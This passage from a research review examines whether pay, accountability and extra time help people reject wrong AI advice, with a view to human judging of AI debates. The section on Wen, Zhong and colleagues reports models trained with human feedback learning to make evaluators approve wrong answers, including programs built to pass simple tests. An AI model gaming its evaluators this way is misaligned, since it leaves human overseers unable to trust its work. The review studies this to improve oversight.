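In Study 1, 359 people worked on problems in a university laboratory, about a third of them without the AI assistant. Those without it solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right, a gain of 25.2 points, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a loss of 14.3 points. People with the assistant were also more confident (77% compared with 65%), and those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident than the rest.

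These averages include problems on which people never used the assistant. They opened the chat on only 53% of the problems for which it was set to be wrong. If an unopened chat has no effect, the overall harm of 14.3 points came entirely from the problems on which people opened it, where the harm averaged about 27 points.

When people consulted the assistant, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave treat following wrong advice as a sign of "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the assistant's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach on their own. Somebody who considered the problem carefully, reached that answer alone and then found that the AI agreed would count as having surrendered. Comparing accuracy with and without advice avoids this problem by subtracting the mistakes people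 make anyway.

The second study varied time pressure. The third, with 450 people from Prolific, tested pay and feedback together. One group earned $0.20 for each correct answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and learned immediately after each problem whether they were right. The control group received no bonus or feedback. Everyone had the assistant on six problems and worked alone on one.

Among people who opened the chat, those who were paid for correct answers and given feedback rejected 42.3% of wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed 92.2% of correct advice, compared with 87.6%. Pay and feedback therefore seem to have helped them tell correct advice from wrong advice. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both researchers work, presents this as the optimistic finding in the data.

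The accuracy figures, which include people who ignored the chat, are less encouraging:

| Group | Unaided (*U*) | With true advice (*T*) | With false advice (*F*) | Harm (*U* − *F*) | Gain (*T* − *U*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 11.7 | 26.1 |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 18.7 | 16.8 |

Pay and feedback raised accuracy by 14.8 points when the AI's advice was wrong, but by 21.8 points when people answered without AI. The harm from wrong advice therefore didn't shrink, and if anything it grew. People given pay and feedback were still almost 19 points less accurate with wrong advice than without AI.

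People rejected twice as much wrong advice but were no better protected from it, probably because they solved more of the problems themselves. Somebody who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents will reject an answer of 10 cents and accept an answer of 5 cents, without being any better at judging advice. Rejections of wrong advice rose by 22.3 points, almost exactly as much as unaided accuracy did. The close match is partly luck, because the two figures cover different sets of people, but it means that better problem-solving could account for the whole rise.

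In the control group, wrong advice led people to miss 28% of the problems they would otherwise have solved (11.7 out of 42.4), and correct advice led them to solve 45% of the problems they would otherwise have missed. With pay and feedback, these shares were 29% and 47%. People given pay and feedback solved many more problems, but the advice influenced them about as much as it influenced the control group.

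The same calculation makes pay look more helpful in the film experiments. In the three studies, false advice took away 64%, 62% and 73% of unpaid people's correct answers, and 48%, 41% and 47% of paid people's. By this measure, pay helped even in Study 2, where it hardly changed the harm in percentage points. When a factor such as pay also changes people's accuracy without advice, whether it seems to protect them can depend on whether the harm is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. But for Shaw and Nave's third study, neither measure shows any protection.

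### How far to trust the third study

Unaided accuracy is the least reliable number in the table, because each participant solved only one problem without the assistant, at a random point in the sequence. The harm rose by 7 points, and the published standard errors, if correct, give a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 17. A small protective effect is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

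Two other comparisons gave similar results. The first pooled the data from all of Shaw and Nave's experiments, which added many more unaided answers from people without pay or feedback. In that analysis, pay and feedback raised unaided accuracy by 18.1 points and accuracy with wrong advice by 14.4, so the harm from wrong advice again grew slightly. The second was the gap between *T* and *F*, which measures how much a person's score depends on whether the AI is right. This gap, which is calculated without the unaided answers, was 37.8 points in the control group and 35.5 with pay and feedback, and the difference was not statistically significant.

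The rejection rates have a different weakness because they cover only people who chose to open the chat, and pay and feedback may have changed who did. For example, someone who learned from the feedback that she was doing well alone might have stopped consulting the assistant and dropped out of the count. Random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start, but the people who opened the chat in each group may not have been. The accuracy figures don't have this problem because they cover everyone.

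The experiment combined pay with feedback, so we can't tell what either did alone. Someone who gets the bat-and-ball problem wrong and finds out immediately learns that these questions contain traps, which helps on the next one even without pay. They may also learn that the assistant makes mistakes. Separating the effects would take two more groups, one with only pay and one with only feedback. An improvement in this experiment therefore isn't necessarily due to pay. Still, the combination didn't protect people from false advice, since their accuracy depended about as much on whether the AI was right as it did without pay or feedback.

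The difference between the questions may explain why unaided accuracy rose so much here and not at all in two of the three film studies. People can solve a bat-and-ball problem by trying harder, but effort can't help them remember the colour of a turtle they never noticed. Petty and Cacioppo's distinction between motivation and ability predicts this difference. It also suggests that an accuracy bonus would help most on questions people could answer themselves if they made the effort.

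For most practical purposes, that kind of help is worth having. Pay and feedback raised accuracy to 45.5% with wrong advice and to 81.0% with right advice. That is useful to an employer who wants correct answers, whatever happened to the difference between *U* and *F*. In debate, too, a dishonest debater wins less often if the judge works out the answer herself. But people want debate mainly for questions that the judge can't work out alone.

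Better judges also need a better adviser. Suppose the AI is right with probability *q*, and that *T* and *F* stay the same as *q* changes. Its advice then raises average accuracy only if

*qT* + (1 − *q*)*F* > *U*, or *q* > (*U* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*).

The threshold is 11.7/37.8, or 31%, for the control group and 18.7/35.5, or 53%, for the group with pay and feedback. The results are consistent with these thresholds, since the assistant in the experiment was right about half the time. People in the control group solved 49.6% of problems with the assistant and 42.4% alone, while those with pay and feedback solved 63.3% with it and 64.2% alone. The assistant helped the control group, but on average it gave no benefit to people who were trying hard and learning from their mistakes.

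### Bonuses when people oversee an AI

Experiments on overseeing AI come closer to the work of a debate judge, although their tests of pay are weaker. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports experiments in which human raters assessed examples with or without an AI's help. Some help included only search results and evidence, while another version added the AI's reasoning and verdicts. The researchers then repeated the experiments with a bonus for the raters. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier found that higher pay reduced over-reliance on AI, but this bonus did not. Overall accuracy did not increase significantly, and the AI's help became less useful to the raters, though they did seem to do better on some harder examples. Anything else that changed between the two rounds could also have affected these results.

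Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, randomised whether people knew about a bonus. They gave 192 people from Prolific four two-option questions each, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could have known the answers, and their first guesses were right 55% of the time. Participants then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, and could revise their answers. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its first answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

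Recchia and colleagues told only half of their participants about a £6 bonus that all of them were eligible for on top of £18.16. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on how often people were right, on the probability they gave to the correct answer, or on how far they moved towards the model's answer.

This is weak evidence against paying for accuracy, because the bonus depended on whether another AI could learn from a person's way of questioning the model, not on the person's own accuracy. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 each person's conversations, told it to imitate their strategy on 72 new questions, and offered the bonus if its accuracy rose from 75% to at least 85%. Nobody earned it, though one person who had held very long conversations got GPT-3.5 to 84.9%. Participants couldn't know what to ask the model to produce such an improvement, so even motivated ones might not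 have changed their approach.

The experiment was also small for testing whether the bonus helped people reject wrong answers. The model's first answer was wrong on only one question per person, so about 96 such questions were answered with knowledge of the bonus and 96 without. The bonus would have had to change accuracy on these questions by about 20 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

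The same experiment by Recchia and colleagues also bears directly on debate, because half the participants read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, before the conversation. Reading the arguments had no significant effect on final accuracy overall, which was 73% for those who read them and 69% for those who didn't. The model alone scored 75%. But when the model's first answer was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were right significantly more often than those who hadn't.

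That result was exploratory, and it isn't clear that the arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Conversations with the model multiplied the odds people gave to its answer by about three if they had read both arguments and by about five if they hadn't. This reduction in trust didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. People who had read the arguments also gave probabilities that were further from the truth on average, presumably because they trusted the model less even though it was right three times out of four. However, Recchia and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on the questions where the model was right, so their result may reflect more than general distrust.

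In 72 of the 192 cases in which GPT-3.5's first answer was wrong, the participant still ended up with the right one. In 20 of these, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40 others, the participant drew out contradictions in the model's replies, pieced the answer together from them, or both. A more capable model, or one trying to deceive, would give a motivated judge fewer contradictions to find.

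In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid far more for correct answers, but did not randomly assign who could earn the bonuses. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on the same subjects. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question and had about 20 minutes to research it online. Half also received research suggestions from the AI. The first 67 people earned $17.50 a question whether or not they were right. The remaining 39 earned that plus $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions, for up to $675 in bonuses.

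Accuracy was 74% in both waves among people without the research suggestions, and rose from 72% in the first wave to 75% in the second among those who had them. The instructions also changed between the waves, for example by letting people stop once they had reached a conclusion, so this small rise may not be due to money. A separate group of ten people who researched without any AI answer scored 73%. In both waves, people who had seen GPT-4's answer became more confident in it after their research, including when it was wrong.

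## Would larger stakes or accountability do more?

Perhaps a few cents is too little to make people as careful as professionals. In the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, 10 cents was at stake on each answer, while a chemist judging an AI's claim about a reaction has a reputation to protect. Economists raised the same objection to psychology experiments long before chatbots existed. They argued that the reasoning errors psychologists find in the laboratory should shrink or vanish once enough money is at stake.

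Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with a bonus worth about a month's income. They recruited 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where a research budget goes further. Each student answered two questions for a flat fee, then two questions of another kind for a possible bonus. To win the bonus, they had to correctly answer whichever of those last two questions was picked at random. Some students could win 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30), and others 13,000 ($130), or 108% of the median student's monthly income. Enke and colleagues estimated that the larger bonus was equivalent to about $2,350 in the US.

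The questions all had correct answers and well-known ways of getting them wrong. Some came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, the source of the bat-and-ball problem. Others tested whether people neglect base rates. In one example, 1% of women screened at 40 have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A woman with a positive result has about an 8% chance of having cancer, but people usually guess far higher. A third task, the Wason selection task, asked which of four cards to turn over to test a rule such as "all the even-numbered cards are green on the other side". The base-rate and card problems each came in an abstract version and a more intuitive one.

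| Task | Seconds per question, small bonus | Seconds per question, large bonus | Correct with small bonus (%) | Change with large bonus (points) | Largest gain within the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection test | 157 | 213 | 38 | +9.9 | 18 |
| Base rates, abstract | 303 | 445 | 11 | −2.7 | 4 |
| Base rates, intuitive | 369 | 560 | 25 | +7.5 | 18 |
| Cards, abstract | 175 | 227 | 19 | −4.8 | 3 |
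| Cards, intuitive | 106 | 135 | 59 | +2.8 | 14 |

The large bonus made students spend 39% longer on the questions, so they presumably believed they would be paid and wanted the money. But their accuracy rose significantly only on the reflection test. The gain on the intuitive base-rate problems could be real or due to chance, and there is little room for any gain on the abstract problems.

The last task, on anchoring, is the closest to advice. Students saw a number, either about 20 or about 80, that they knew was arbitrary because it depended on the last digit of their phone number. They said whether a quantity, such as the minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below that number, and then estimated the quantity. With the small bonus, people who saw the high number gave estimates about 30 points higher than people who saw the low one. With a month's income at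 stake, the difference was about 31 points. Given the uncertainty, the higher stakes could have reduced the anchoring effect by up to roughly 30%, so they might have helped about as much as they did with film trivia. They clearly didn't eliminate the effect.

Enke and colleagues also asked 68 people, mostly professional researchers, to predict the results. On average, these forecasters expected the small bonus to improve performance by about 25% over no bonus, and the large one to add another 25%. So the intuition behind the objection is common among people who run such experiments, but it was too optimistic for these tasks.

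These figures may be less precise than reported. Everyone in a session had the same bonus, because the laboratory worried that students would compare payments. The published standard errors account for each student answering two questions, but not for other differences between sessions. If they are too small, the gain on the reflection test is less certain and gains elsewhere are harder to rule out. The unpaid questions always came first, so only the comparison between the two bonuses is randomised.

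### Lack of effort and lack of skill

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999), though written two decades earlier, offers a possible explanation for why a month's income helped with the bat-and-ball problem but not the mammogram problem. It compares mental effort to labour, and the skills, rules and tricks that a person brings to a task to capital. Higher pay can get people to try harder immediately, but capital takes much longer to build, often years. A bonus announced at the start of an experiment can therefore mostly only get people to make more use of the skills they already have.

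Someone who thinks the ball costs 10 cents needs only a reason to check, because adding up reveals the mistake. The bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. But a person who has never learned how to combine a base rate with a test result can spend an extra two minutes on the mammogram problem and still have no way to solve it. Among the Nairobi students, an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy. This is a correlation, and people may also spend longer on questions they find hard, but it doesn't suggest that most of the students would have reached the answer with a little more effort.

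Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies that varied performance pay, and the most common result was no effect on average performance. Pay tended to help with memory, clerical work and some kinds of judgment, where attention or persistence makes a difference. In an experiment by Libby and Lipe (1992), people studied 28 checks that an auditor might look for in a company. Those paid for performance worked about three minutes longer than those on a flat fee. They recalled more items (12.0 compared with 9.8) but did hardly any better at recognising them in a list (16.3 compared with 15.8).

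Incentives can also help some people more than others. Awasthi and Pratt (1990) paid people about $2.42, in 1997 dollars, for each judgment problem they solved. The share making errors fell only from 46% to 41% overall, but it fell from 44% to 21% among people who scored high on a test of perceptual ability. If AI advice works similarly, a bonus that doesn't help an average Prolific participant might greatly help someone who can already evaluate the argument.

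More effort can even make people's judgments worse. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to predict from students' grades which of them had won honours. They gave people a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat. Unpaid people mostly used the formula and got 66% right, while people paid 10 cents a prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right. The difference is small, and Camerer and Hogarth say that findings of this kind need replication. Still, the formula is a reasonable stand-in for an AI that is usually right, and people may be tempted to overrule such an AI too often when the stakes are high.

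The review is a limited guide to what very large payments do. Camerer and Hogarth included studies they happened to know of, along with all those in four economics journals from 1990 to 1998, and they counted results instead of pooling them. Many of the studies that found no effect may have been too small to detect one. Camerer and Hogarth noticed that going from no performance pay to a little changed behaviour more often than going from a little to a lot, and guessed that very large incentives would add little. The Nairobi results mostly support that guess, though even the small bonus made little difference there.

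Professionals have usually worked under high stakes for years, which gave them reasons to study, practise and remember their mistakes. A bonus offered during a study can make participants somewhat more careful, but it can't give them what professionals learned over those years. If professionals resist false arguments better than online participants do, their higher stakes may be part of the reason, but mainly because those stakes led them to acquire skill earlier.

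### Paying people to judge the news

Political headlines can be false, as an AI's arguments can, whereas nobody was trying to tell the Nairobi students anything false. In four experiments, researchers asked 3,364 people in the United States to tell true headlines from false ones and offered some participants up to $1 for judging correctly. In the first experiment, those offered money judged 11.0 of 16 headlines correctly, compared with 10.4 for the others.

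The improvement came almost entirely from the true headlines. Unpaid people in that experiment accepted 38% of true headlines that suited the other party, and paid people accepted 52%. In the pooled data from all four experiments, pay significantly increased belief in all eight true headlines. It didn't significantly reduce belief in any of the eight false ones, and it increased belief in one.

When paid, these participants got better at telling true headlines from false ones because they believed more of the true ones. A judge who responded to pay this way would believe an honest adviser more but be fooled by a dishonest one as often as before. The true headlines were also an unusual case, in which participants lacked the motivation to answer accurately. Many seem to have had some idea that an unwelcome story was true, perhaps because they recognised the news outlet, and a dollar was enough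 to make them admit it. They may have had no idea which stories were invented.

The one-dollar bonus was a weaker incentive than it sounds, because participants needed 13 correct answers to earn 50 cents and 15 to earn the full dollar. A typical participant got 10 or 11 right and earned nothing extra. A larger or more reachable bonus might have reduced belief in false headlines as well.

In the fourth experiment, some people got no money but read that most people value accuracy and that sharing false stories hurts a person's reputation. They also learned that they would see their score at the end. This approach raised acceptance of true headlines from the other party from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% for money, but didn't significantly improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

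### When the outcome affects the judge

In the exam experiment by Petty and colleagues, the stake was the chance of having to sit the exam. Its benefit is clearest with weak arguments attributed to the Princeton professor's commission. Students with nothing at stake ended at 0.25 on the standardised attitude scale, while students who might face the exam ended at −0.38. A personal stake seems to have stopped them from deferring to a prestigious name. An AI that relies on a confident tone and offers little support for its claims should have more trouble persuading a judge who has a personal stake.

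Students with and without a stake recalled about the same number of arguments, and the number they recalled was almost unrelated to how much they agreed. Petty and colleagues concluded that persuasion depended on how people evaluated the arguments, which is encouraging only if a judge can evaluate them well.

Later researchers questioned how general the pattern is. Johnson and Eagly argued that research traditions had used "involvement" to mean different things. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* calls the results of studies on this kind of personal stake "somewhat unstable". Judges may count as involved because their own money depends on a policy, because they identify with one side, or because they only want to be right, and these three kinds of judges might read the same argument very differently.

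### Having to answer for a decision

Professionals also have to explain their mistakes to other people. Researchers have studied this accountability in real and simulated cockpits, where people make two kinds of error with automated aids. They make omission errors when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors when they follow the system even though it is wrong. Commission errors are more like believing a false AI argument.

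In a laboratory experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some people that they would have to answer for particular parts of their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. The benefit therefore seems to depend on what people have to answer for, and an employer who mostly asks how many AI outputs a reviewer approved per hour shouldn't expect the same result.

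Accountability had a less clear effect on professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but in a later analysis of the same data, pilots who said they *felt* accountable did better. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested accountability on two groups of people and also reports results for those who saw themselves as accountable. This pattern doesn't show that feeling accountable makes people check their instruments, because conscientious people may do both. The experimenter's instructions may also add little because pilots already feel responsible.

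The laboratory result fits the distinction between effort and skill. When the automated aid was wrong, more reliable information contradicted it, and people mainly had to check that information. A debate judge often has no such information to check.

### A month's income against a false argument

Suppose an AI argues for a false claim about a chemical reaction, and the judge will earn a month's salary if she gets the answer right. If the argument contradicts itself or contains an arithmetic error, the money should help her, as it helped students with the bat-and-ball problem. If finding the flaw takes chemistry she doesn't know, she will probably read longer and do no better. And if the argument looks stronger the more closely she reads it, she could end up more convinced than a judge with nothing at stake.

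High stakes might do more in a debate than in a one-sided persuasion study. A rival debater can point to the faulty step, and checking a particular step is often easier than finding the faulty one, so the judge may need effort more than skill. But the dishonest debater will answer the objection, and the judge may lack the skill to tell which of them is right.

All of this is inference, because none of these experiments measured whether a large stake reduces the harm from a false argument designed to mislead. Nobody tried to persuade the Nairobi students, the headlines were one sentence long, the question about the exam proposal had no correct answer, and the cockpit automation didn't argue with its users.

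Cost is one obstacle to measuring the effect of larger stakes. In the earlier sample-size calculations, detecting a fall in harm from 25 points to 15 took 3,136 judges answering one question each. If half of them could win $2,350 and 60% of those did, the prizes alone would cost about $2.2 million. With the Nairobi bonus of $130, they would cost about $120,000.

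## Does more time to think help a judge?

The large bonus in Nairobi made students work longer without making them more accurate on most tasks, but those students chose how long to spend. Other researchers have varied time directly, but they have used "time" to mean three different things.

A deadline limits how long a judge has to answer. She can use that time to work through an argument, look something up, or spend longer with the persuader, which increases her exposure. A chemist given an extra hour could check the AI's claim by looking up the reaction, or she could ask the AI follow-up questions and mostly hear more of its case.

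### Thirty seconds per problem

In their second study, Shaw and Nave gave 485 people the same kind of problems and the same chat assistant as in their other experiments. For each problem, 228 of them had a 30-second countdown and 257 had no time limit. Everyone also solved one problem without the assistant.

| Percentage of problems | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the assistant | 46.9 | 32.6 |
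| Correct with the assistant available | 51.9 | 38.9 |
| Opened the chat | 53.9 | 49.9 |
| Followed correct advice, if they opened the chat | 80.3 | 67.4 |
| Followed wrong advice, if they opened the chat | 74.6 | 72.3 |

The deadline made people much worse at the problems, but they followed wrong advice about as often as they did without a deadline. The harm from wrong advice also hardly changed. Across all of Shaw and Nave's experiments, the deadline lowered accuracy by 13.5 points without the assistant and by 11.3 points when its advice was wrong, so the harm was about two points smaller under time pressure. A real change of several points in either direction could have gone unnoticed, because the hurried group gave only 227 unaided answers.

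The deadline might still have made people less selective, since they followed correct advice 13 percentage points less often but wrong advice only 2 points less often. Shaw and Nave tested this by looking at the interaction between the deadline and the kind of advice. The deadline multiplied the odds of following correct advice, relative to wrong advice, by an estimated 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.10). The interval just includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the result isn't statistically significant. But it also includes 0.4, which would mean that hurried people are much worse at telling good advice from bad. The study therefore leaves open whether the deadline made people less selective.

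Shaw and Nave counted a problem as wrong if the time ran out, so someone who had read the correct answer and was still typing it got the same score as someone who believed a false one. Some of the 14-point drop in unaided accuracy therefore comes from problems people didn't finish. A supervisor who runs out of time can often ask for more, which does less damage than approving a false answer.

The treatment of timeouts may also explain why the pooled analysis and the second study, the only one with a deadline, give different figures for hurried people. Among those who consulted the assistant and got wrong advice, the share who adopted its answer is about 80% in the pooled analysis but 72.3% in the second study. Leaving unanswered problems out of one count but not the other would produce a gap like this. If that is the reason, people who answered in time followed wrong advice slightly more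 often than people with neither a deadline nor a bonus, who followed it roughly 76% of the time in the pooled analysis.

Shaw and Nave also report that time pressure tripled the odds of cognitive surrender. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the odds compare people who adopted the assistant's wrong answer with people who rejected it and solved the problem. The deadline cut the second group from about 18% of cases to 6%, while the share who rejected the wrong answer but still got the problem wrong rose from about 6% to 14%. A deadline that only made people worse at arithmetic would raise the odds even if they trusted the assistant as much as before.

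Thirty seconds is also very short. The students in Nairobi spent 157 seconds on each question from the same family of problems, even with the small bonus. The study therefore compares people who had as long as they wanted with people who had too little time. It doesn't show what happens when a judge gets far more time than she would choose to take, such as a day for one hard question.

### Pathologists in a hurry

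Professionals under time pressure also seem to lean on an AI somewhat more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task after a two-week break with an AI's estimates. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI was a working system, very accurate on about half the images and often wrong on the rest.

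Rosbach and colleagues found that in about 7% of AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone became wrong after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. Under time pressure, these reversals were not more frequent, but the errors in them were larger, and across all the images the experts moved significantly further towards the AI's figure.

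Seven per cent of 560 estimates is about 40 cases, too few to rule out a moderate change in frequency. The experts may also have been right to rely on the AI more when they were rushed, since its help improved their performance overall and offset some of the decline caused by the time limit. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which people relied on automated aids more under time pressure and a 2022 experiment in which they relied on them less.

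### Second thoughts about headlines

The best evidence that reflection helps people reject falsehoods comes from an experiment that didn't involve AI. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) recruited 1,012 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant saw 16 political headlines taken from social media, half true and half false, and said whether each headline described something that had happened.

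About 600 of these people judged every headline twice. They had seven seconds for the first answer, the average time people in a pretest took to read a headline, and had to remember a pattern of five dots while they gave it. Then they saw the headline again and could take as long as they liked, with no dots to remember. Everyone else judged each headline once, without a time limit.

After reflection, people believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones, so they became better at telling the two apart rather than more distrustful in general. The fitted coefficients imply that the odds of accepting a false headline fell by roughly a third. For example, if 30% of people accepted a false headline in a hurry, about 23% would still accept it after thinking again. A separate test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines gave the same pattern.

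In the experiments that paid people to judge headlines, by contrast, the money mostly increased belief in true ones. The money may have overcome people's reluctance to accept unwelcome news, while extra time may have let them notice that a story was implausible, but this is a guess because the experiments used different designs.

People favoured headlines that suited their own party by the same amount in their first and second answers, so reflection did not make them more partisan. Under Petty and Cacioppo's account of biased scrutiny, people would use extra time to find reasons for what they want to believe, but here they didn't, at least on average.

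People who first answered in a hurry gave slightly less accurate final answers than people who answered only once, both on neutral headlines and on political headlines that favored the other party. A judge who has to record a quick first impression before hearing the arguments may therefore lose some of the benefit of thinking longer afterwards.

Bago and colleagues dropped the 4% of first answers that came too late, so timeouts can't explain their result. However, they lifted the deadline and the memory task together, so the improvement can't be attributed to time alone. The seven-second deadline was also barely long enough to read a headline, and part of the benefit may have come from being able to finish reading it. Most people already doubted the false headlines, and nobody was arguing for them. If an AI answered each doubt as it arose, people would also have its answers to consider during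 their extra time.

### More time with the persuader

In most experiments with AI advice, some of the extra time people take goes to reading what the AI wrote. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and chose again. They took four times as long over the second choice with a written explanation as without one. They also took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Spending less time when the AI agrees is a sensible way to save effort, but it means judges give the least attention to errors they share with the AI.

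Spending more time reading an AI's explanations can do harm. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared an AI's bare predictions with predictions that came with explanations, some written to be extremely persuasive. People who saw the extremely persuasive explanations took much longer than anyone else. Explanations made people rely on the AI more, but much of the increase came on items where the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed. A researcher looking only at response times could have mistaken the slowest group for the most careful one. These analyses were exploratory, and response times varied a great deal.

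The political persuasion studies also suggest that people are persuaded more when they are exposed to more of an AI's argument. A conversation persuaded people more than a short message did, and the AI was no longer more persuasive than coached debaters once it was limited to human length and speed.

Observing how long people choose to take doesn't show whether more time helps them judge better. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were better at rejecting wrong AI advice but also rejected more correct advice. That looks like general distrust. Deliberating longer may have made people more distrustful, but it's equally possible that people who already doubted the AI took longer to decide. When the stakes were higher, people tended to rely more on the AI, even when it was wrong.

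*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, describes an earlier experiment in which people with more decision time were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation. More time should have this effect when the recommendation is good, but when it is bad, the judge has used the extra time to persuade herself to accept it.

### Three minutes for a long passage

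People who judge each answer in a few minutes have mattered in AI development because companies use human ratings to train chatbots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to catch.

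Wen and colleagues trained two small models that are very weak by today's standards. One answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote short programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers screened out careless evaluators and paid for accuracy, for example $3 for a correct judgment about a passage and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

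The table shows how often the evaluators were wrong overall and how often they approved a wrong answer. The two rows for passages differ in the ratings used for training.

| Task | All errors, before RLHF (%) | All errors, after RLHF (%) | Wrong answers approved, before (%) | Wrong answers approved, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
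| Passages, general chatbot ratings | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but they became better at getting evaluators to approve wrong answers. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance.

Wen and colleagues used time limits because people who rate AI answers in practice rarely have much time. They note that public ratings of chatbots often come from untrained users who spend perhaps a minute. Their three- and ten-minute limits followed earlier experiments, and they call them "decent yet not redundant". Their evaluators were fairly careful compared with those users.

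Three minutes was too short to read the average passage, though. It was about 5,000 tokens, very roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The evaluators used all three minutes whichever model they were judging. Groups of three to five people with no time limit wrote the answer key, so people who could read the whole passage were able to settle these questions. More time would probably have helped the evaluators a lot.

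It's less clear that more time would have helped with the programs. The students spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet they made more mistakes. Evaluators in a pilot had usually relied on two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model in training for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. The trained model wrote programs that were hard to read but passed simple tests. One program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set.

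An evaluator could spend another hour writing tests of that kind and feel surer while learning almost nothing. The full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem and came from people without a time limit, did expose the errors. More time would have helped the evaluator only if she had used it to think of a different kind of test.

Wen and colleagues kept the time limits the same for both versions of each model, so the rise in errors came from the training. They didn't directly test whether a longer limit would have reduced that rise. They also didn't measure how well the evaluators would have done without the model's answer, so the harm from false advice is unknown.

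### Does a judge need something to check against?

*Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* points out that slower thinking can help only if it makes sounder thinking more likely. This suggests that more time helps a judge facing a false argument only when she has something to check the argument against.

More time can help a judge who has no outside source to consult. Participants in Bago and colleagues' study got better at rejecting false headlines after reflection, without any new information. They did have general knowledge of what politicians tend to do and how fake stories tend to sound. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling true headlines from false, and their advantage was larger after reflection than before it. So if time helps only judges who have something to draw on, that something must include what they already know. This version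 of the claim is close to Petty and Cacioppo's view that motivation is useless without ability.

Judges can accept wrong answers even when they have a way to check them. Anyone can check a bat-and-ball answer with simple addition, yet lifting the deadline didn't measurably change the harm from wrong advice. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had 20 minutes and the internet, and still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. The students judging programs could run any test they liked. People in these experiments either didn't use the means they had to catch the error or ran a check that the wrong answer passed. A debate could help with both problems, because an opponent who has read the passage can quote the relevant line.

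It is harder to say whether judges need something to check against for extra time to help, because these experiments don't compare extra time with and without it. Researchers could test this with the passage task by giving judges either three minutes or an hour, with or without the passage, and showing them either a false argument or none. If judges do need something to check against, extra time should reduce the harm from the false argument only for those who have the passage.

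On the same assumptions as the earlier sample sizes, the experiment would need about 3,100 judges answering one question each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between those two reductions. At £12 an hour, wages would be about £20,000, far less than the prizes in a high-stakes experiment. The difficulty would be getting people on Prolific to use the hour, since most would presumably answer after a few minutes and move on to another study.

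## Do judges learn from experience which advisers to distrust?

Most participants in persuasion studies talk to an AI only once, without knowing its record. Someone whose job is to supervise AI systems would use the same one for months and see it succeed and fail many times. One-off studies could therefore overstate the harm a dishonest AI would do, because people might learn to ignore it. They could also understate the harm, if people come to rely on a system that has worked well and stop checking it. Claude's influence declined over the ten questions of Liu and colleagues' paid quiz, but every adviser was right about half the time, so the quiz can't show how a better or worse record would change an adviser's influence.

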